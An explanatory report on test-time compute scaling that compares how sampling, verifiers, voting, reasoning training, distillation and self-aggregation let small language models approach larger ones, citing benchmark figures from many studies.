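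Two studies came to different conclusions about small models. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its best method was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer the question, further copies read these answers and write better ones, and a final copy combines the results. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B.

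The table lists these results alongside those of Liu and colleagues. Without help, the Qwen2.5 and Llama models write one chain of thought, and the Qwen3-VL models answer directly. With help, the Qwen2.5 models use methods with a verifier, the Llama models use mixture-of-agents, and the Qwen3-VL models write a chain of thought.

| Test | Models | Small, with help | Large, without help | Large, with help |
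|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 91.0% | 83.8% | 91.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 51.2% | 64.3% | 71.4% |
| WeMath (mathematics with images) | Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | 71.6% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| LogicVista (logic with images) | Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | 57.6% | 44.4% | 66.5% |
| RealWorldQA (perception) | Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | 69.8% | 77.3% | 74.6% |

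On MMLU-Pro, none of the methods raised the 8B model's score to 53%, even with more compute than the 70B model uses for a single answer. At equal compute, the 8B model scored about 13 points lower than the 70B model. Wunderlich and colleagues measured compute as estimated running time, including the time to move the model's parameters from memory. They also ran both models with heavily rounded parameters, which may have hurt the 8B model more.

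The two Llama models had no trained verifier, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects in which a small model may not know enough. Both could explain why the 8B model did so much worse than Liu's small models did in mathematics. Wunderlich and colleagues also tested a system in which 70B models wrote the answers and the 8B model only combined them, which scored 69.6%. With the roles reversed, the system scored 52.9%. Having a strong model combine the answers did little to make up for weak candidates, much as Cobbe and colleagues had found with verifiers.

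In the vision-language results, the small model loses its advantage when the larger one also reasons. With a chain of thought, the 4B model beat the 32B model's direct answers on both WeMath and LogicVista, but it took an average of 5.9 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 seconds for the 32B model. With its own chain of thought, the 32B model took 12.2 seconds. It then outscored the 4B model with majority voting, which took 44.8 seconds, on all five tests that Sammani and colleagues report for the Qwen models. A developer with about 12 seconds per question would do better with a single chain of thought from the larger model.

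Sammani and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most from extra inference. This is true of the 2B model on WeMath, where majority voting raised its score from 35% to 64%. But on LogicVista, chain of thought added 17 points to the 4B model's score and 22 to the 32B model's. Two older small models they tested often ignored the instruction to reason and answered directly, so they had little to gain.

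On RealWorldQA, which mostly tests whether a model can see what is in a picture, reasoning lowered the scores of both model sizes. A more structured form of chain of thought lowered the 4B model's score from 71.8% to 64.2%, although majority voting raised it slightly. Sammani and colleagues found that a model uses the image mainly at the start of its answer, then relies increasingly on its own text. When they removed the image from the model's memory after about 200 generation steps, accuracy hardly changed. An early mistake about the picture can therefore persist and lead to others. When they cut off the 4B model's reasoning at 300 tokens, its score fell by 11 points on WeMath but rose by almost one point on RealWorldQA.

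### No method is best for every model

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several inference-time methods on eight open models and found that none was best in all cases. The tests used three sets of AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

One study compared voting among a model's shortest answers with voting among its longest. To see which should work better, it measured how often short and long answers were correct. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 got 61% of its short answers right and 48% of its long ones. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%. Keeping only the shortest answers would therefore help R1 and hurt Qwen3-32B on hard problems. On easy problems, all eight models were right more often when they answered briefly.

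Beam search did not help any group of models in this study, and some became less accurate as the beam grew. This is consistent with the gains that Snell and colleagues found on harder questions, because the two searches used different criteria to choose which partial answers to keep. Agarwal and colleagues had no verifier, so their search kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability. The most probable text can contain a mistake, and a wider search only makes finding that text more likely.

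Liu and colleagues found that the best method also depends on the generator's size. For models below 7B, best-of-N worked best on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, while for the 72B model, best-of-N worked best at every level of difficulty. They suggest that a small model needs the verifier to guide each step, whereas a large one can usually reach a sound solution without that guidance.

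Similar methods can also give opposite results depending on how the model is trained. Revision helped PaLM 2 in Snell's study, where the model had been specially trained to revise its answers. Wunderlich and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to criticise and improve its own answers without such training, and it was less accurate than with a single chain of thought, despite using more compute.

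## When the right answer is missing or cannot be recognised

Generating many answers can make up for a model's smaller size only if the model sometimes gives the right answer and some method can pick it out from the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues measured how far each condition holds as the number of answers grows into the thousands.

"Large Language Monkeys" sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 8B and 70B on four sets of problems: GSM8K, MATH, programming contests, and MiniF2F, which asks for proofs in the formal language Lean. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, an agent running DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts to fix each reported bug in real software. With one attempt each, GPT-4o beat all three models on every task. With enough attempts, all three models' coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

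Brown and colleagues also tested much weaker models on MATH and the programming contests.

| Task | Model | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| MATH | Pythia 160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Programming contests | Gemma 2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Programming contests | all eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

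Some of Pythia's 57% probably comes from lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted and many MATH answers are small whole numbers.

At equal inference compute, Llama 3 8B had higher coverage than the 70B model on MiniF2F, GSM8K and MATH, but the 70B model was almost always better on the programming contests.

### Why coverage grows so slowly

For most models and tasks, coverage c roughly followed the formula

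c = exp(−a × k^(−b))

where k is the number of samples and a and b are positive constants. With a = 3 and b = 0.3, for example, coverage is 5% with one sample, 47% with a hundred and 83% with ten thousand. The fit was poor in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on MiniF2F.

This slow growth is puzzling because the chance that all k samples fail on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the mix of easy and hard problems in a test. If the success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k over all problems is 1/(k + 1). This leaves 1% of the problems unsolved after 99 samples and 0.1% after 999. A problem with p = 0.5 is almost certain to be solved within the first 20 samples. After k samples, about 95% of the remaining failures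 are on problems with p below 3/k.

More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). Reducing failures tenfold then takes 10^(1/b) times as many samples, or 10 times as many for b = 1 and 100 times as many for b = 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on Pythia's answers to 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, and the success probabilities had the predicted concentration near zero. An exception also supports the explanation. In a separate experiment on prompts that try to make a model produce harmful text, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on every prompt within the budget. With no very hard prompts, the success rate rose faster than a power law.

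The number of extra samples a smaller model needs to match a larger one therefore depends on the test as well as on the models. Brown and colleagues found that, on a given task, models of the same family have coverage curves of similar shape, but weaker models need more samples to reach the same coverage. A smaller model would then need a fixed multiple of the larger one's samples, whatever the target. But in Villalobos and Atkinson's formula for AlphaCode, the multiple grows with the target. Neither pattern is certain to continue beyond the measured range.

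### Problems that sampling does not solve

The formula for c approaches 100% as k grows, so it does not account for problems that the model cannot solve at all. If p is zero on 5% of the problems, coverage cannot exceed 95%.

Sampling cannot prove that p is zero. After 10,000 failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.03%. But a very small p is no better in practice, because if p is one in a million, it takes about 690,000 samples to have an even chance of at least one success. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed on the programming contests because they had seen too little code in training. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can make such problems solvable.

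When more candidates of the same kind don't help, different kinds can. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) studied puzzles in which a system must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Their system used DeepSeek V3.2 to write five programs per puzzle and ranked them by how well they reproduced the example pairs. With two submissions allowed per puzzle, it solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles, about 95% of what a perfect choice among the five programs would have achieved. On most puzzles, either most of the programs were right or none were.

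Moghe and Chin then let the system start a new search for patterns whenever a program failed on the examples. The score rose to 67.25%, using about 2.5 times as much compute. Average candidate accuracy rose almost as much, from 46.4% to 56.2%, which suggests the gain came from better candidates rather than better selection.

### Missing facts

Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific facts from their estimate for most language tasks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested such a task in *Inside-Out*. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

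Sometimes a model has learned an answer that it fails to produce. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal calculations whether a proposed answer was right. On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12%. A further 40% gain was out of reach because the right answers were not in the sample.

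*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. It finds that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95–98% of the tested facts. They fail to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answer directly, but only 11–12% when they reason first. Extra inference can thus recover some stored facts, but it is less useful for closing the gap between small and large models, because missing facts account for a larger share of a smaller model's errors.

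Longer reasoning adds little after the first improvement. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Some models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On one test, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower setting. In one example, it began with a guess that a scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and became fairly sure of the wrong date.

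Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. A model calculates its output from the question and its parameters, so the output cannot contain more information about an arbitrary fact than the question and parameters do.

### The gap between coverage and selection

In mathematics, by contrast, Brown and colleagues found that the right answer was usually present but hard to pick out. On 128 MATH problems, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. They tried to select the correct answer with a majority vote, with the scores of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and with a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same increase in samples, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

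A right answer that appears once in a thousand samples cannot win a vote. The reward model could in principle have found it, because right answers usually came with sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama 3 8B reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most one time in ten, 11 of 15 solutions had valid reasoning, and three of the other four were for a problem with a mistake in the answer key.

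### What happens when wrong answers pass

Programs are easier to check than mathematical reasoning, but tests can miss mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that these missed mistakes set an upper limit on what a weak model can achieve.

Suppose a model generates answers until a verifier accepts one, and the system submits that answer. Each answer is right with probability p. The verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then has one of three results:

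- a right answer passes, with probability p
- a wrong answer passes, with probability f(1 − p)
- a wrong answer fails, with probability (1 − f)(1 − p), and the model tries again

Only the first two end the process, so the chance that the submitted answer is right is

accuracy = p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Accuracy of a single answer (p) | f = 0.25 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 34% | 84% |
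| 20% | 50% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 91% | 99% |

The formula does not include the number of samples. With f = 0.1, a model with p = 0.2 stops after 3.6 attempts on average, and a model with p = 0.05 stops after about seven. A larger budget hardly matters, because some answer, right or wrong, has usually passed before the extra attempts are used.

A model with p = 0.05 and this verifier therefore can't match a larger model whose single answer is right half the time. It would need a verifier with f of about 0.05 or less to do that, and f below about 0.006 to match a model that is right 90% of the time.

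Verifiers can also reject right answers. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less serious because the model can try again, but if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, each new attempt is another chance for one to pass. If the verifier accepts only a share c of the right answers, f in the formula becomes f/c, so rejecting half of them is as harmful as doubling f. Such errors are common. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 contest problems on solutions known to be correct, and on 35 problems at least one of these solutions failed.

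Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to decide which programs were correct. One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off the decimals, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. The formula shows that weaker models would have a higher share even if every model had the same f, because they submit more wrong programs to the tests for each right one. Most of the effect came from tasks whose tests were poor.

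For Llama 3.1 8B, they describe 58% of the HumanEval problems as easy, with an average p of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with an average p of 0.13. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. With these figures, the formula gives 96% accuracy on the easy problems and 37% on the hard ones, so unlimited resampling raises the overall score from 56% to about 72%.

The first few attempts bring most of the benefit. Of the problems whose first program is rejected, 83% are hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much damage as a right one does good, these figures imply that the system should stop after two attempts. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much damage as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models shown, even with the cost of generating programs set to zero.

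The ceiling applies to a system that submits the first answer to pass. A system can also collect many passing answers and vote among them, much as AlphaCode did when it grouped its programs. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, 34% of the passing answers are right. The right answer wins the vote if the wrong ones are varied enough that no single wrong answer reaches 34%.

### How much better verifiers can help

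Better verifiers raise the maximum accuracy. If two checks each pass 10% of wrong answers and make their errors independently, only 1% of wrong answers pass both. For a model with p = 0.05, the maximum accuracy then rises from 34% with one check to 84% with two. The checks have to be different, since running the same tests twice usually gives the same result.

For formal proofs, f is practically zero because Lean checks every step. Stroebl and colleagues treat such proof checkers as perfect verifiers. Any increase in coverage therefore raises the final score, which is how Llama 3 8B could overtake GPT-4o's single attempts on MiniF2F. Brown and colleagues propose translating ordinary mathematical questions into Lean so that more tasks benefit. A faulty translation would bring the problem back, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

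Trained verifiers have improved, at least in school mathematics. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) had models answer GSM8K problems many times and used a second model, the judge, to choose among the answers. When the judge was the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with a simple prompt, the error fell at first and then rose as the number of answers grew. When the judge was a Qwen model of the same size that its developers had trained to check each step of a solution, the error kept falling almost steadily, roughly as a power of the number of answers.

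This result is more encouraging than the plateau that Brown and colleagues found on the same kind of problem. But GSM8K is easy for recent models, so it does not show that a 7B judge can recognise a rare correct solution to a hard problem. Liu and colleagues needed a 72B verifier to get the best results from a 7B model, which uses up much of the compute the smaller model saves.

### When more sampling beats more training

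Halder and Pehlevan also analyse the choice between sampling and training in a model simple enough to solve with equations. They replace the language model with a statistical predictor that learns a linear relationship from n noisy examples. For each new question, the predictor's possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, whose centre is a distance Δ from the true value. The predictor draws k answers from this curve, and a judge picks the one closest to its own estimate of the true value.

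If the judge's estimate is exactly right and k is large, the expected squared error is

error ≈ (π × s² / k²) × e^(Δ²/s²)

Doubling the number of samples divides the error by four. The exponential factor is large when the truth lies far from the curve's centre, where the predictor's answers rarely fall. Training reduces this factor by moving the centre closer to the truth. When examples are already plentiful, doubling n roughly halves Δ and hardly changes s.

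| Distance of the centre from the truth | Error after doubling the samples | Error after doubling the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.3s | divided by 4 | divided by 1.07 |
| Δ = 1.4s | divided by 4 | divided by about 4 |
| Δ = 3s | divided by 4 | divided by about 850 |

Sampling is thus the better choice when the predictor is already nearly right, and training is much better when the predictor is far off. Halder and Pehlevan find that sampling's advantage shrinks as the task gets harder, which in this model means noisier examples. This agrees with the results of Snell and colleagues, whose small model did best on easy questions. However, the comparison leaves out cost, which a developer pays once for training examples but on every question for samples.

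If the judge is poor, drawing more samples can increase the error. As k grows, the chosen answer gets closer to the judge's estimate, so the error approaches the square of the distance between that estimate and the truth. For a single random answer, the expected error is Δ² + s². If the judge misses the truth by more than the square root of this sum, a very large number of samples is worse than one. With a moderately poor judge, the error can fall at first and then rise, as it did with Mistral. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores then helps, because it follows the judge less strictly.

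Halder and Pehlevan treat their experiments with language models as only qualitative support for their equations. The equations show why both the model and the judge matter, but not how much extra inference compute would make up for a smaller model in a real system.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

An essay or a piece of advice can't be checked against an answer key or a test, and a simple vote is useless because no two essays are the same. Moghe and Chin describe one substitute, which is to have a language model pick the response that agrees best with the others. Another is to score several replies with a reward model and submit the highest-scoring one. Brown and colleagues cite work in which this produced better chat replies than a single attempt, but they call creative writing an open problem because it requires subjective comparisons. None of these studies estimates how much training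 compute such a gain would replace.

The gain is also hard to measure. If the same reward model chooses the reply and grades it, the grade rises with the number of drafts whether or not readers like the result. A fair test needs separate judges, preferably people.

Stroebl and colleagues found some evidence that programs which wrongly pass a verifier are also worse in ways it doesn't check. They asked models to follow style rules, such as a naming convention, a maximum line length or a comment on each line. For all the models and all four rules they tested, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set broke the rules more often than correct programs did. Weaker models produce more of these programs, so a user who resamples from one until the tests pass is likely to get code that is harder to read as well as more often wrong.

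## Models trained to reason at length

In the methods described so far, a program outside the model controls how the extra compute is used, for example by sampling a hundred answers, running a search or counting votes. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to use the extra compute without such a program. Before it answers, o1 writes a long chain of thought, breaking the problem into parts, checking for mistakes and trying other approaches. Developers call models like this reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, which followed soon after, was the first model with downloadable parameters to match o1, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025).

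Reasoning models need more compute for both training and answering questions. The developer does the additional training once, but every question then takes more compute because the model generates a longer answer.

### How the training works

The developer starts with a language model that has already been trained and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check. The model then practises on them by reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

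1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs tests if the solution is code. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each solution did than the others.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the better solutions become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

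The training doesn't require people to mark individual steps, as the step-level verifiers described earlier did. If solutions that include double-checking are right more often, the training makes double-checking more common, even though double-checking lengthens the answers.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, the score for solution i in step 3 is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

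where r_i is its reward. Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem gets at least one right answer in only 0.8% of groups of eight. Almost everything it learns therefore comes from problems it can already solve some of the time.

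### What reasoning training is worth

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning models in three steps:

1. Take the models of one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that gives the benchmark score for each amount of training compute.
2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was probably built from, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Find the point on the curve where an ordinary model would reach the reasoning model's score, and divide the training compute at that point by the ordinary model's training compute.

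Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, do not rise at a constant rate with training compute. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than random guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 12 percentage points.

The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9 for o1 at its high reasoning setting. Epoch AI also used MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set, and a mock version of the AIME competition. It estimated a typical gain of around 10 for early reasoning models, with wide uncertainty. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

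The additional training took little compute. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as its predecessor, o1. If both models started from GPT-4o and the 20% limit holds for o3, reasoning training for o1 added less than 2%.

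The tenfold gain also includes the effect of longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought before the answer, so the effect of reasoning training can be separated from the effect of length. Epoch AI found that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Since the two effects multiply to 10, each is a gain of about 3.2 times, or half an order of magnitude (OOM).

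Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. These figures allow a rough estimate of the exchange rate for each increase.

| Change | Gain in training compute | Increase in tokens | OOM of inference per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, short answers | about 3.2× | 2–3× | 0.6–1 |
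| Extended thinking added | about 3.2× | 10–20× | 2–2.6 |
| Both together | about 10× | 20–60× | 1.3–1.8 |

The combined rate is somewhat better than that of AlphaCode's small models, which would need 2 OOM or more above the compute of one of their own answers. Most of the advantage comes from the first row, where the developer's main expense is training. Once the model has learned to reason, replacing each further OOM of training compute takes 2 OOM or more of inference compute.

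These figures are rough. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It assumed Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and it says o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Other improvements between two models can also distort the result, and some test questions may have been in the training data. DeepSeek's models didn't help with the estimate because DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model behind R1, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

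The gain also varies by task. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared pairs of models on all the benchmarks in its collection and found that reasoning brought practically no improvement on about 10% of them, but more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. The 10% probably understates the share of real tasks that would not benefit, because most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and tasks with such answers are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning.

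### More reliable, or more capable?

Reinforcement learning might improve a model by teaching it to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. For a small model meant to replace a larger one, only the first would extend the range of problems it can solve with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing coverage before and after training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, generating eight solutions per problem in each round. They tested it on 821 new problems from the same source and on 500 problems from MATH.

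| Training steps | New problems, 1 answer | New problems, 256 answers | MATH, 1 answer | MATH, 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

During training, single answers became far more accurate, but coverage with 256 answers hardly changed at first and then fell. On MATH, the fully trained model's single-answer accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from the original model's single-answer accuracy to its coverage with 256 answers. On the harder new problems, it was less than a third of the way. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

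The same pattern appeared in mathematics and programming models that other groups trained, and in a model that Yue and colleagues trained to answer questions about images. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32B model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

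Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also calculated that the original model was quite likely to write the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems.

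Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. Coverage can even shrink, because step 4 of the training makes the solutions that earned rewards more probable. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so other texts must become less probable, including some that would have solved a different problem. The trained model's answers are also less varied. Raising the randomness of its sampling to the original model's level improved coverage slightly but did not restore it.

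Reasoning training and mass sampling therefore partly duplicate each other. Sampling finds rare correct solutions by making many attempts at each question. Reinforcement learning makes many of these attempts once, during training, and makes the solutions it finds more common. A developer who has already trained a model this way should expect to gain less from generating hundreds of answers. But the trained model gives better answers without a verifier, while the original model's 69.1% on new problems is only useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among 256.

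*Curriculum* training, which orders problems from easier to harder, may change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This could work because, under the formula for A_i, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Practice on easier problems may raise its chance of solving a harder one from almost zero to a few percent, after which it can learn from the harder problem too.

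The experiments by Yue and colleagues also do not rule out other results. Generating 32 solutions per problem instead of 8 improved coverage, though it remained below the original model's. Yue and colleagues did not test whether much longer training would reverse the result. A model may also be able to solve a problem that is missing from its list of solved problems. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts.

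### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

A small model can also learn to reason by copying a larger one, a method called distillation. The larger model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer fine-tunes the small model to write similar reasoning. DeepSeek released several small models distilled from R1.

Distillation did raise coverage in the tests by Yue and colleagues. They compared a 7B model distilled from R1 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from, and with a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the original at every number of attempts. Unlike a model trained on its own solutions, a distilled model is trained on correct solutions that it would almost never have written.

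A thousand examples can be enough to get a capable model to reason at length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. They also found a simple way to control how long the model reasons. To stop it early, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer. To make it continue, the software suppresses that marker and adds "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. Extending the reasoning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%.

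Most developers use far more data. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B base model on 10.2 million examples (59.5 billion tokens) generated by several leading models. Training repeated parts of this data, for a total of about 165 billion tokens. Qwen's original training used about 36 trillion tokens, so the distillation added less than 0.5% to the small model's training compute.

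This figure leaves out the compute used by the teachers. Generating 59.5 billion tokens also takes relatively little compute. A teacher that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like R1, would need about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ for the original training of the 8B model. But the figure also omits the compute used to train the teacher. If a distilled 7B model performs as well as an ordinary 70B model, part of its ability comes from that uncounted training.

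Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on whether a developer has access to a stronger model. A company that can download R1 or pay for its answers can give a small model its reasoning ability with very little compute. A developer without such access could not repeat the result with the small model's training budget. Comparisons between distilled and ordinary models therefore overstate how much training compute longer answers can replace on their own.

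### Combining long solutions

A model can only take in a certain number of tokens at once, which limits how long it can reason. To use more compute, a system can run many chains of thought in parallel and have the model combine them. Majority voting uses only the final answers, but a model that reads the solutions themselves can combine correct steps from different ones.

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, do this in repeated rounds:

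1. The model writes N independent solutions.
2. The program draws N random groups of K solutions each.
3. For each group, the model reads the K solutions and writes an improved one.
4. The N improved solutions replace the old ones, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3, for T rounds in all.
5. The program picks one of the final solutions at random.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4B model without a separate reasoning phase, with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the method raised the model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.2%, while majority voting with the same number of generated solutions reached 68.3%. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, the method raised accuracy from 27.2% to 47.6%, while voting reached only 35.0%. With the method, the 4B model became competitive with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting,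 both of which ran without it.

The 4B model writes about 160 solutions, sixteen in each of ten rounds, and reads four earlier solutions for nearly every one it writes. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, so the total is about five times what the written text alone would suggest. R1 uses about nine times as many parameters per token as the 4B model, so a single R1 answer would have to be almost 90 times as long as a typical solution from the 4B model to use the same amount of compute.

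The method improves selection more than coverage. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions was right. In mathematics, this share stayed about the same from round to round, while the average accuracy of the solutions rose towards it. Correct reasoning spread through the group, but the model seldom found a correct answer that was missing from the first sixteen solutions. A larger N raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution, but average accuracy took more rounds to reach it. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the 4B model gained only 5.5 percentage points, slightly less than with voting.

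After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 4B model did worse with repeated aggregation than the untrained version on four of five tests. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training, where the model solved problems alone, and testing, where it had to combine solutions. When they included groups of solutions in the training problems, the trained model beat the untrained one on four of the five tests.

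Hu and colleagues built their whole system, PaCoRe, around this kind of training. Its 8B model first writes 32 solutions in parallel. The program keeps only the conclusion of each solution, so that all 32 fit into the model's input. The model then reads those conclusions and writes four new solutions, and after reading the four it writes a final one. Hu and colleagues left problems out of training if most of the conclusions were already right, so that the model could not succeed by copying the majority.

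The table gives the accuracy of several models, with the tokens they generated per problem in brackets.

| Test | 8B, one solution | 8B, PaCoRe | Qwen3-235B, one solution | GPT-5, one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.4% (48,000) | 94.5% (1,796,000) | 82.3% (32,000) | 93.2% (16,000) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.6% (34,000) | 78.2% (1,391,000) | 74.5% (21,000) | 83.5% (13,000) |
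| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3% (35,000) | 16.0% (1,451,000) | 18.2% (23,000) | 26.0% (14,000) |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 33.3% (1,700) | 48.0% (95,300) | 60.3% (1,600) | 71.1% (5,000) |

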